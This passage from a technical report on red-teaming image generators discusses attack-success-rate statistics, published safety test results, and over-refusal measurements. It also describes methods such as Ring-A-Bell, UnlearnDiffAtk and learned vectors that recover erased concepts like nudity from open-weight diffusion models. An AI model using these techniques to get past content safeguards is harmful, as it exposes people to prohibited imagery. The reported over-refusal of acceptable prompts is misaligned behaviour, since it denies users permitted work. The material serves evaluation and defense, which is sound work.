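How testers count attempts can greatly change the success rate, even within one run. In tests by Kharlapenko and colleagues, scored by Gemini, the FGPI reconstruction succeeded with 6.7 percent of its prompts, but only 2.9 percent of its images broke the rules.

The gap grows when testers group prompts by strategy. Suppose a tester tries five strategies, writes 40 prompts with each, and generates three images from every prompt. Of the 600 images, 18 break the rules. They come from 12 prompts, nine written with one strategy and three with another.

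| What counts as an attempt | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| An image | 18 of 600 | 3% |
| A prompt (best of three images) | 12 of 200 | 6% |
| A prompt from the best strategy | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| A strategy | 2 of 5 | 40% |

A developer can look at the image rate to see how many requests an attacker needs, and at the strategies to see how many approaches to block.

The success rate also depends on whether refused prompts are counted. If a product refuses 60 of 100 prompts and 4 of the remaining 40 produce a violation, the success rate is 4 percent of all prompts but 10 percent of the prompts that produced an image.

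### What repeated tries do to a success rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 2 percent and three attempts, this is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 percent. With 50 attempts it is 64 percent.

The formula gives the wrong answer when some prompts work much better than others and the attacker keeps repeating the same prompt. The table shows three sets of prompts, each with an average success rate of 2 percent.

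| How the prompts behave | One image | Best of 3 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt works 2% of the time | 2.0% | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| One prompt in ten works 20% of the time, the rest never | 2.0% | 4.9% | 10.0% |
| One prompt in fifty always works, the rest never | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The formula matches only the first row. In the other two, it overstates how much repetition helps, because most prompts never work, no matter how often the attacker sends them. An attacker who picks a new prompt at random each time does better, and the formula then holds for all three rows.

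*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 modified with ESD, a method meant to erase nudity. With one fixed seed per prompt, 28 of 200 images (14.0 percent) contained nudity. With 20 seeds per prompt, 510 of 4,000 did (12.75 percent). One seed per prompt was therefore enough to estimate the average rate fairly well.

The fixed seed was much less reliable as a test of any particular prompt. Prompts that passed with it still produced nudity in 7 percent of images with other seeds. By subtraction, the 28 prompts that failed must have produced nudity in roughly half of their images with other seeds. For another erasure method, Forget-Me-Not, prompts that passed produced nudity in 55 percent of images with other seeds.

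A tester can use a few attempts per prompt to estimate the success rate over many attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes a model in which each prompt has its own probability of success, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1. The tester fits the curve to the small sample and extrapolates from it to more attempts. The estimate depends on the curve being right for prompts that have not yet succeeded, and a small sample contains little information about those.

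### When two success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare. The paper gives the analogy of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Collecting more patients would not make that comparison fair. The second condition, measurement validity, is that each rate must accurately measure the quantity it is meant to estimate.

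To meet these conditions, a tester has to define success, the range of harmful goals that the prompts represent, and the attacker's resources. The tester also has to state how the results of several attempts combine into one success or failure.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that an earlier comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, a language model, was incoherent because it measured success differently for each attack. The developers of Generation Exploitation reported that their attack succeeded 89 percent of the time, against 31 percent for a rival called GCG. But they had generated one response per prompt for GCG and 392 for their own attack, from which a scoring model picked the most promising one. A prompt that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the comparison couldn't show which attack was better.

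The researchers then repeated part of the experiment while varying the temperature, which controls how random a language model's responses are. Single responses succeeded about 20 percent of the time at all but the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, because many prompts that had almost never worked gained a small chance of working.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain prompts to a smaller version of Llama 2, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83 percent of the prompts succeeded at least once. In another team's test on that model, the best of 17 purpose-built attacks succeeded 88 percent of the time. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the 17 attacks scored below 60 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that anyone who reports a best-of-*k* rate should show that the attack beats simple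 repetition. For an image generator, that means sending the original prompt with *k* different seeds. The experiments used old text models, but the same arithmetic applies to image generators.

Poorly chosen prompts can make a measurement invalid even when the counting is fair. Another team's prompt set included ten supposedly prohibited political prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, while seven were borderline and two were acceptable. A high success rate on those ten prompts is therefore weak evidence about safety. A judge that makes different mistakes on different systems can also make two equally safe products appear to differ in safety.

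These conditions matter only for comparing rates, since one confirmed image is enough to show that a failure is possible.

### Two ways to describe one test

OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 shows how much the choice of denominator can change the rates calculated from a single set of results. The system card sometimes calls the standard mode "instant".

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
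| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violations, as a share of all images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations the image check caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violations the prompt check caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Violations at least one check caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Violations both checks missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe outcomes, as a share of all images | 3,085 (99.1%) | 6,886 (99.2%) |

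In thinking mode, the checks missed 58 of the 464 violations, or 12.5 percent. Those 58 images were 0.8 percent of all 6,944 images, so 99.2 percent of outcomes were safe.

The 99.2 percent answers the question of how often one of OpenAI's test prompts leads to a safe outcome. The 12.5 percent answers the question of how often the checks fail once the model has made a prohibited image. The two are linked:

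share of images that escape = share that are violations × share of violations missed

The rate of unsafe outcomes is the share of images that broke a rule multiplied by the share of those images that the checks missed. This is 22.0 percent × 3.9 percent in standard mode and 6.7 percent × 12.5 percent in thinking mode, both slightly under 0.9 percent. Of thinking mode's 6,886 safe outcomes, 6,480 were images that broke no rule, and only 406 were due to the checks.

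The 99.2 percent figure alone doesn't show how many violating images would get past the checks if attackers found prompts that work better than OpenAI's. If violations in thinking mode rose to 22 percent of images and the checks still missed 12.5 percent of those violations, the share getting through would be about 2.8 percent of all images, more than three times the share in the test.

The thinking-mode total is larger because OpenAI reran its prompts. The first run of 3,112 prompts produced too few violations to measure the checks accurately. Since 6,944 is not a multiple of 3,112, some prompts must have run more often than others. OpenAI does not say which, and if they were the ones more likely to produce violations, the 6.7 percent is too high.

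### How far a measured rate can be from the true one

A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95 percent of repeated tests. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent images, and with a reasonable number of both successes and failures, the interval is approximately:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

This works badly for rare events, so testers should use a method designed for small counts, such as Wilson's. Wilson's method gives an interval of 0.6 to 1.3 percent for the share of images that escaped in OpenAI's test in standard mode, and 0.6 to 1.1 percent in thinking mode. These intervals overlap, and the data don't show that either mode is safer overall. However, the share of violations missed was higher in thinking mode, with an interval of 10 to 16 percent, compared with 3 to 6 percent in standard mode.

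These intervals assume that all the images are independent, but images from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. A tester can allow for this with the correlation *ρ* between two images from one prompt. With *m* images per prompt:

effective number of images = actual number ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

The ESD results above imply a correlation of about 0.4. The 4,000 images therefore give only as much precision as about 465 independent ones, and the margin of error on the 12.75 percent rate grows from about 1 percentage point to 3. A tester who already has a few seeds per prompt and wants a more precise average should write more prompts.

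Another solution is to bootstrap over prompts, as *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) does in its study of images that depict things too literally. The tester draws prompts at random from the test with replacement, keeping all of each prompt's results, until the new set is as large as the original. The tester repeats this many times, calculates the rate for each set, and takes the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the rates. If prompts share strategies, the tester should draw whole strategies instead. RISE's second stage used only five strategies, which is too few for a reliable interval.

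### Comparing versions on the same prompts

In April, OpenAI found that 0.87 percent of test images escaped the safeguards of Images 2.0 in standard mode. In September, it reported 1.64 percent for the same version, as the baseline for Images 2.5. The prompts, the grader or the safeguards may have changed in between. The rate for the larger 2.5 model was 1.09 percent, which looks worse than Images 2.0 when compared with the April figure but better when compared with the September baseline.

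OpenAI avoided this problem by giving all the versions in the September test the same prompts, so it could apply McNemar's test to the prompts where the outcomes differed. Suppose an old version fails on 40 of 1,000 prompts and a new one on 25. If the new version fixed 15 failures and added none, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. If the two versions share only five failures, the old one failed alone on 35 prompts and the new one alone on 20. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, so readers also need the number of prompts on which only one version failed, which OpenAI does not publish.

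OpenAI compared two new models with Images 2.0 on three outcomes, both overall and in nine policy areas, which makes 60 comparisons. Even if the models performed identically, its 5 percent significance threshold could produce about three false alarms. OpenAI states that it did not adjust for this. The Bonferroni correction, a simple adjustment, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here would lower it to about 0.08 percent.

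Twelve of the 60 differences passed the unadjusted threshold. They form six pairs, each with more safe images and fewer blocked requests. None concerned the most important outcome, the share of prompts that led to a prohibited image reaching the user.

Picking the best of several attacks tends to overstate its success rate. If ten attacks each have a true success rate of 5 percent and a tester tries each on 100 prompts, the best will typically score 8 or 9 percent by luck. The tester should therefore run that attack again on new prompts before reporting its rate.

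### How many prompts OpenAI probably used

OpenAI does not give the number of prompts in each policy area. The figures of 193 sexual prompts and 39 extremism prompts are inferred from its rounded percentages.

The larger 2.5 model has the lowest failure rate for sexual content, at 0.52 percent. If that represents one failure, the list has between 191 and 194 prompts. Four failures round to the 2.07 percent reported for Images 2.0 only if there are 193 prompts, and the other sexual-content percentages also fit 193. For extremism, one failure rounds to 2.56 percent only if there are 39 prompts. These are the smallest list sizes that fit the percentages, and OpenAI could have used a multiple, such as 386 sexual-content prompts with twice as many failures.

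Images 2.0 failed on four of 193 prompts, and Flare failed on two. The confidence intervals for their failure rates are 0.8 to 5.2 percent and 0.3 to 3.7 percent, respectively, so they mostly overlap. A tester who used a separate list of prompts for each version would need about 2,300 prompts per list to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2 percent to 1 percent. Using the same prompts for both versions can reduce that number.

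Neither 2.5 model failed in 39 attempts on the extremism prompts, but this is weak evidence that the true failure rate is zero. If that rate were *p*, the chance of no failures would be (1 − *p*)³⁹. This is still 5 percent when *p* is 7.4 percent, so a model that fails on about one prompt in 14 could plausibly have had no failures.

### Counting the acceptable requests that a product refuses

A product could get an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything, so a tester also needs to measure over-refusal:

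over-refusal rate = acceptable requests refused ÷ all acceptable requests

In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,600 acceptable prompts that look harmful, such as one for a Minecraft tutorial on destroying buildings with fireworks. They tested five systems on a sample of these and on 1,785 harmful prompts.

| System | Acceptable prompts it refused | Harmful prompts it refused |
|---|---|---|
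| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal and describe the trade-off as fundamental, but their results suggest that some models could improve on both. Through the API, DALL·E 3 refused more harmful prompts and fewer acceptable ones than either FLUX1.1 Pro or Imagen 3. FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5 percent of acceptable prompts about illegal activities but only 58.4 percent of harmful ones, which suggests that its refusals depended on something other than harm.

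Ordinary users would see fewer refusals than this, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, tended to refuse. They also used a language model to filter out unacceptable prompts. In a human check, more than 92 percent of the remaining prompts in each category were acceptable, so a small share of the refusals may have been justified.

All five systems are now old, but a more recent benchmark shows that products still differ greatly. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test for stereotypes, Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2 percent of requests, compared with 0.3 percent for GPT-Image-2. Nano Banana 2 refused 44.0 percent of the prompts about race, including some neutral ones that it refused with all three seeds. The 21.2 percent covers all prompts, not just neutral ones, so it is not strictly an over-refusal rate.

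The refusals also distort the benchmark's main result. The researchers could calculate Nano Banana 2's average bias score only from the prompts it accepted, so the score covers an easier or harder set of prompts than the other systems' scores do. A success rate that leaves out refused requests has the same flaw.

OpenAI's two system cards give results only for prompts meant to cause violations, so readers can't tell whether either version blocks acceptable requests more often than the one before.

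### From test prompts to real use

A test's failure rate can't be multiplied by the number of images people make to estimate how many prohibited images reach them. In OpenAI's test of thinking mode, 0.84 percent of images got past the safeguards. At that rate, a service whose users made a billion images a week would give them 8.4 million prohibited images a week, but only if every user sent prompts like those in the test. OpenAI warns that its figures do not represent normal traffic.

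The calculation depends on the share of real requests that resemble the test prompts, which OpenAI has not published. If the share is one in 10,000, the weekly total falls to about 840 images, and if it is one in 100, the total is 84,000. Even with the correct share, the total would leave out violations that ordinary requests cause by accident and those that adaptive attackers find.

A developer can measure the rate of violations in images that reach users by having people review a random sample of them. Because violations are rare in ordinary traffic, the sample has to be very large. If reviewers found no violations in 300,000 images, the true rate could still be about one in 100,000. At a billion images a week, that would be 10,000 prohibited images each week.

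## Testing erased concepts with adversarial prompts

Concept erasure matters most for open-weight models, because it changes the weights and so stays in place after a download. Once a developer has erased a concept, such as nudity or an artist's style, a plain request for it usually fails. But erasure may only have suppressed the concept, so that other inputs can still produce it. Testers search for these inputs, which are called adversarial prompts.

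### How erasure works

Many later methods build on ESD (Erasing Stable Diffusion), published in 2023, or compare themselves with it. ESD uses two copies of the model, keeping one frozen and training the other. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, give its training target, which in words is:

training target = estimate without prompt − *η* × (estimate with concept − estimate without prompt)

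Both noise estimates come from the frozen copy, and *η* sets the strength of the erasure. Training adjusts the second copy until its estimate for the concept's name matches the target. The formula is the usual guidance formula for image generators with the sign reversed.

Suppose that, for one value in the picture, the original model estimates 0.5 without a prompt and 0.7 with the concept's name. With *η* at 1, the target is 0.3. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model would use 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 2.0. If the edited model's estimate without a prompt is still 0.5, it would use 0.5 − 7.5 × 0.2 = −1.0. The concept's name now steers the picture away from the concept at every step, so the ordinary prompt fails.

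Training covers only the phrase the developer chose. If the original model's estimate for that phrase is a distance *D* from the target, and training brings the edited model's estimate within *d* of the target, the model's response to the phrase must have moved by at least *D* − *d*. This guarantees nothing about other phrases. *AEGIS* (Li, Li et al., 2026) used ESD to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then measured the edited model's response to four related words. The response changed clearly for the closest synonym but little for the other three.

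UCE, another erasure method, calculates new weights directly, without training, so that the concept's words produce something more general. ConceptPrune sets the neurons most closely associated with the concept to zero. SAFREE leaves the weights alone and alters each prompt's vectors.

SAFREE has an obvious flaw for open-weight developers, because users can delete the code it adds. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to edit the weights instead. They also found that three add-on methods, including SAFREE, made image generation 14 to 126 percent slower on SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, whereas developers have to edit the weights only once. Erasure is also much cheaper than training a new model on filtered data. But Xiahou and colleagues do not hold the developer responsible for what users do by modifying the weights, and such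 users may be able to restore the erased concept through relearning.

### Four standard attacks

Four attacks published in 2023 and 2024 are still the usual tests of erasure. They differ in what they search for and how much access to the model they need.

Ring-A-Bell is a black-box attack that finds its prompts without using the model under test. It takes pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they include the concept, and averages the differences between their vectors to get a direction for the concept. It then adds this direction to the vector of an ordinary prompt and searches for a prompt whose vector is close to the result. The tester only needs to send the finished prompt to the model, so the attack can also be used against a hosted service.

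Prompting4Debugging is a white-box attack that needs the gradients of the edited model and a copy of the original. It searches for the prompt that minimises:

(edited model's estimate with the new prompt − original model's estimate with the concept's name)²

If the gap is small, the edited model responds to the new prompt much as the original did to the forbidden one.

UnlearnDiffAtk also needs gradients, but it uses a picture of the concept instead of the original model. It adds known noise to the picture and searches for the prompt that lets the edited model estimate that noise most accurately. The estimate improves when the model links the prompt to what the picture shows.

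Circumventing Concept Erasure uses nearly the same objective but searches for a vector instead of words. The technique, called textual inversion, keeps the model's weights fixed and learns from a few example pictures:

learned vector = the vector that minimises (added noise − edited model's estimate with that vector)²

The vector does not have to match any word, so the attack can use inputs that no sentence could produce. But users cannot type a vector into a chatbot, so the attack matters mainly for models that people run themselves.

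All four attacks could bring back erased concepts. For instance, Li and colleagues reported that with ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 20 percent of a set of prompts produced nudity before any attack, and 76 percent did after UnlearnDiffAtk modified them. These results are now mostly of historical interest, because newer erasure methods resist some of these attacks much better.

### When the attack does worse than asking

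*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (September 2026) tested four methods for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the percentage of ordinary prompts that still produced nudity, then the success rates of two attacks. The results in the first two columns come from 20 random seeds per prompt, or 4,000 images per method.

| Erasure method | Ordinary prompts | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
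| ACE | 12.3 | 0.20 | 2.81 |
| Receler | 17.3 | 1.38 | 19.14 |
| ESD | 12.8 | 45.68 | 76.35 |
| EAP | 28.6 | 53.13 | 21.74 |

ESD did better than EAP against Ring-A-Bell but far worse against UnlearnDiffAtk. The ranking of the two methods therefore depended on which attack was used.

Against ACE, Ring-A-Bell succeeded with only 8 of 4,000 images (0.20 percent), while ordinary prompts produced nudity in 491. The attack's prompts may be so unnatural that the edited model often draws no person, but the two sets of prompts also describe different scenes, which may explain some of the gap. A report that gave only the Ring-A-Bell result would make ACE look about 60 times safer than it was with ordinary prompts.

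The classifier may undercount nudity even for ordinary prompts. Five students labelled images from half the prompts and found nudity in 24.6 percent of ACE's images and 24.0 percent of ESD's, about twice the classifier's rates for the full set.

The researchers attribute failures that appear only with some seeds to the training, because methods such as ESD pick the starting noise at random. Much of that noise would not have led to the concept, so training on it does little to remove the concept where it does appear. They instead generate pictures from 20 noise samples, score them with a nudity detector, and train on the four with the highest scores. Used with ESD, this method reduced failures on ordinary prompts from 510 to 201 of 4,000.

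Results from the same paper suggest that erasure is also incomplete on newer models. Ordinary prompts, with no adversarial attack, produced nudity in 39 percent of images from the original FLUX.1 [dev], an open model from Black Forest Labs. An erasure method called EraseAnything reduced this to 25 percent, and adding the remedy reduced it to 18 percent.

### Training against the attack

Some developers use attacks while erasing the concept. AdvUnlearn repeatedly searches for an adversarial prompt against the partly edited model, then trains the model on that prompt in place of the concept's name. STEREO applies textual inversion to learn a series of vectors that still recover the concept after partial erasure, then uses them to determine what to remove.

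AEGIS, from Li and colleagues, also trains on adversarial prompts, but it learns a vector near the centre of the phrases related to the concept and pushes the model away from that vector instead of from a single word. Using this kind of target with ESD, without the rest of AEGIS, reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 76 to 26 percent.

The table shows how often three attacks recovered nudity in Li and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, in percent.

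| Erasure method | Prompting4Debugging | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 83.10 |
| UCE | 93.62 | 79.58 | 33.10 |
| ESD | 87.94 | 73.24 | 69.72 |
| AdvUnlearn | 80.14 | 64.79 | 59.86 |
| STEREO | 45.77 | 14.08 | 7.04 |
| SalUn | 19.86 | 11.27 | 7.04 |
| AEGIS | 12.06 | 8.45 | 3.52 |

AdvUnlearn did only slightly better than ESD, even against UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for prompts in much the same way as AdvUnlearn's training does. UCE, which doesn't train against attacks, did much better than AdvUnlearn against Ring-A-Bell. Li and colleagues always edited the network that estimates the noise, to keep the comparison fair. Developers can also apply AdvUnlearn to the text encoder, which might give different results.

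STEREO, which trains against learned vectors, also protected against attacks it had not trained on, but unevenly. UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts recovered nudity only 14 percent of the time, while Prompting4Debugging's succeeded 46 percent of the time. Both attacks use gradients to find prompts, so a defence that works against one attack may fail against a similar one.

AEGIS has the lowest rates in the table, but its developers ran the tests, and its lead over SalUn may be due to chance. The UnlearnDiffAtk percentages are consistent with a set of 142 prompts, so the gap of 2.8 points would be four prompts. That is too few to be statistically significant under McNemar's test, however the two sets of failures overlap. AEGIS has a clearer advantage in image quality, which SalUn damaged badly. All three attacks search for prompts, so the table doesn't show how well AEGIS withstands a learned vector.

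The noise remedy in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* doesn't train against adversarial prompts, so it offers another test of whether protection carries over from one attack to another. Applied to ESD, it cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 76 to 23 percent but Ring-A-Bell's only from 46 to 36 percent. The remedy would have seemed much more effective than it was if the researchers had used only UnlearnDiffAtk.

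### Why the rankings change

*Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, including its own, CASE. The table shows the percentage of tests in which NudeNet detected nudity. MMA is MMA-Diffusion, another source of adversarial prompts, and the last column is Circumventing Concept Erasure.

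| Erasure method | Ordinary prompts | Ring-A-Bell | MMA | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 34.7 | 23.2 |
| MACE | 6.0 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 83.1 | 78.9 |
| AdaVD | 38.2 | 70.1 | 16.0 | 100.0 | 76.1 |
| Receler | 14.9 | 20.7 | 56.0 | 93.2 | 59.2 |
| ESD | 15.2 | 24.9 | 62.0 | 95.8 | 64.1 |
| SAFREE | 5.7 | 19.2 | 86.0 | 83.1 | 22.5 |
| UCE | 19.6 | 42.7 | 94.0 | 99.2 | 51.4 |
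| CURE | 26.3 | 59.2 | 98.0 | 98.3 | 32.4 |

Of the eight methods, MACE was second-best against MMA but worst against a learned vector, while SAFREE was among the worst against MMA and the best against a learned vector. The rank correlation between the two sets of results is about −0.36, so success against one attack did not predict success against the other. This is probably because each method blocks only some inputs, and each attack searches a different set of inputs.

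AdaVD had the third-lowest rate against MMA, but on ordinary prompts it produced nudity 38.2 percent of the time, slightly more than the 37.7 percent for the model with nothing erased. A tester who used only MMA could have recommended AdaVD even though it had no visible effect on ordinary requests for nudity.

The October 2026 results from Xiahou and colleagues show that rankings also change with the concept. They tested SDXL-Turbo with MMA and UnlearnDiffAtk prompts. ConceptACP is their own method, and SAEUron is an add-on that suppresses the concept while the model runs. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

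| Erasure method | Nudity, MMA | Nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk | Van Gogh style, UnlearnDiffAtk | Church, UnlearnDiffAtk | Parachute, UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0 | 36.6 | 14.1 | 44.3 | 29.2 |
| ESD | 38.2 | 30.8 | 26.3 | 45.5 | 22.5 |
| UCE | 36.7 | 30.4 | 7.9 | 27.3 | 5.8 |
| SAEUron | 11.5 | 18.1 | 12.5 | 35.2 | 34.2 |
| ConceptACP | 16.6 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.7 |
| ConceptPrune | 6.3 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 15.9 | 12.5 |

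For nudity, SAEUron resisted MMA attacks better than ConceptACP but resisted UnlearnDiffAtk less well. UCE barely protected against attacks on nudity but had the best result for parachutes. ESD appeared to make the Van Gogh style easier to recover than it was in the original model.

These results provide little evidence of what a determined attacker could do. Xiahou and colleagues tested SDXL-Turbo with a fixed set of prompts that UnlearnDiffAtk, an adaptive attack, had found on Stable Diffusion 1.5, instead of running the attack on SDXL-Turbo itself. Even with nothing erased, those prompts produced nudity on SDXL-Turbo only 37 percent of the time. The researchers acknowledge that such prompts transfer poorly between models and call for a test designed for SDXL-Turbo.

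Ordinary prompts again worked better than the attack. After UCE had "erased" parachutes, 63.6 percent of images from ordinary prompts still contained a parachute, compared with 5.8 percent from the borrowed adversarial prompts. UCE's first place for parachutes therefore depends on testing with the much weaker adversarial prompts.

Naming the attack is not enough to specify a test. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against Receler was 19 percent in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, 65 percent in Li and colleagues' tests and 93 percent in Moon and colleagues'. All three studies erased nudity from early versions of Stable Diffusion. Differences in test prompts, judges or how Receler was trained could explain the gap, so it is unsafe to compare success rates for different methods when they come from different papers.

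### Is a learned vector a fair test?

An attack that learns a vector from pictures of the erased concept may supply what the model has lost. Textual inversion, which learns such a vector, was originally a way to teach a model something new from a few photographs, such as the appearance of a user's own pet. The same technique might restore nudity to a model from which it had truly been erased.

On the other hand, the attack leaves the weights unchanged. A single vector in Stable Diffusion 1.4 contains 768 numbers, far too few to store a collection of photographs, so most of the ability to draw the result must already be in the model. That ability could still be general. A model that can draw skin, bodies and poses may need only a little guidance to combine them.

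The results from Moon and colleagues count against the simplest form of the objection, that the vector supplies the concept by itself. If it did, it should have worked about equally well on every edited model, but its success rate ranged from 22.5 to 78.9 percent. Success evidently depends on what the erasure method did. But a low rate doesn't prove that the concept is gone, because the edit may have damaged something else needed to produce the picture. For example, Kim and colleagues found that after STEREO had erased nudity, the model drew people who were barely recognisable. SAFREE's rate, by contrast, is low because it alters the vectors before they enter the model, a step that anyone with the weights can switch off.

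To help settle the question, the tester could run the same attack, with the same pictures and budget, on a similar control model whose training data never contained the concept. If the attack succeeded 60 percent of the time on the erased model and 55 percent on the control, the vector would probably be supplying most of the concept. If it succeeded only 5 percent of the time on the control, the erased model must have kept something the attack could use. Training a control model is expensive, so the tester could instead compare how many pictures the attack needs for the erased concept and for an unfamiliar one of similar complexity.

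Whether the test is fair also depends on what the developer claims. If the claim is that the concept is no longer in the model, the developer can reasonably object that the attack may have put it back. That objection fails if the claim is that people cannot use the released model to make the prohibited images, because an attacker can learn a vector and share it as a small file. Testers need authorisation to test either claim this way for CSAM, because the attack needs illegal images to learn from and would produce more if it worked.

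### A minimum set of tests

No single attack can support a claim that a developer has erased a concept from an open-weight model. The evidence suggests at least these tests, on each erased concept:

- Ordinary prompts that name or describe the concept in different ways, with about 20 seeds each, on both the original and the edited model.
- A black-box attack such as Ring-A-Bell.
- Prompting4Debugging and UnlearnDiffAtk, each run afresh on the edited model.
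- A learned vector, with a control if the developer claims that the concept is gone.
- At least one attack that the developer did not use in training or to choose settings.

For a hosted service, the first two tests matter most, because users can't access the weights or enter a vector. The developer should still run the gradient-based attacks, since an attacker may find prompts on a similar open model and try them on the service.

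The ordinary prompts provide a baseline for the attacks. An attack that succeeds less often than they do is a weak test of the erasure, so its low success rate shouldn't count as evidence that the erasure method works.

The tester should publish every rate and, as in other red teaming, judge the method by the highest one. By that measure, seven of the eight methods that Moon and colleagues tested failed at least 83 percent of the time. CASE's highest rate was 35 percent, but its developers chose the attacks.

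## Testing whether the concept is still in the model

A developer who erases a concept may have removed it, so that the model no longer represents it, or only suppressed it, which blocks the usual ways of generating it but leaves it recoverable. The outputs can look the same, because in both cases a request for a dog returns a clean picture of something else.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that a diffusion model draws a coherent picture even when the prompt is a random string of letters. So a model that is prompted for a dog and draws something else may have lost the ability to draw dogs, or it may be steering away from them. They call the first "destruction-based removal" and the second "guidance-based avoidance".

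Searching for better prompts can reveal that a concept was only suppressed, but it can't confirm that the concept was removed. In Stable Diffusion, every prompt influences the image through the cross-attention layers, and erasure methods such as UCE edit only those layers. According to *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), the weights these methods usually edit make up 2.23 percent of the noise-estimating network in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.27 percent in the larger SDXL. Editing them can cut the link between the word "dog" and the image while leaving the rest of the network unchanged, so a failed prompt attack shows only that those prompts didn't get past the edit.

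### Asking the model to finish a picture

Testers can get around the prompt by giving the edited model a partly generated image. Lu and colleagues used the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 to run the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps in generating an image of an erased concept, then used the edited model to run the rest. They tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three artistic styles, and used a classifier to check for the concept.

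ESD-x is a version of ESD that changes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u changes other parts of the network. RECE works like UCE but repeatedly looks for text vectors that still recover the concept and erases those too. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the concept less likely. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. The table shows how often the concept appeared, in percent.

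| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned vector | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 |
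| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

RECE resisted UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts almost as well as gradient ascent did, but a model erased with RECE still completed the erased concept more than a third of the time when given an image only five denoising steps into generation. A tester who relied on UnlearnDiffAtk alone would have judged the two methods about equally effective.

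STEREO's result is harder to interpret. Its rate rose from 3.2 to 21.2 percent when the original model did ten steps instead of five. The extra steps may have reached something that STEREO left in the model. But they also gave the edited model a more finished picture to start from, and the original model scored only 78 percent when completing its own pictures.

The same doubt is stronger for inpainting, in which the tester hides part of a picture and the model fills the gap. The classifier found the concept in 62 to 69 percent of pictures for all seven methods, against 78 percent for the original model. But it scored the whole picture, including the part the tester supplied, so much of the score may come from pixels the model did not generate. Lu and colleagues also measured how well the filled area alone matched the concept's name. On that measure, STEREO was furthest from the original model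 and UCE was closest.

Deng and colleagues use a similar test, which they take from earlier work by Sharma and colleagues. The original model makes 50 reference pictures of the concept. The tester adds noise to each, equivalent to going 60 percent of the way back to pure noise, and the edited model then cleans it up with an empty prompt. Two scores describe the result:

Concept Retrieval Score (CRS) = similarity between the cleaned-up picture and the reference picture

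Concept Confidence Score (CCS) = a classifier's confidence that the cleaned-up picture shows the concept

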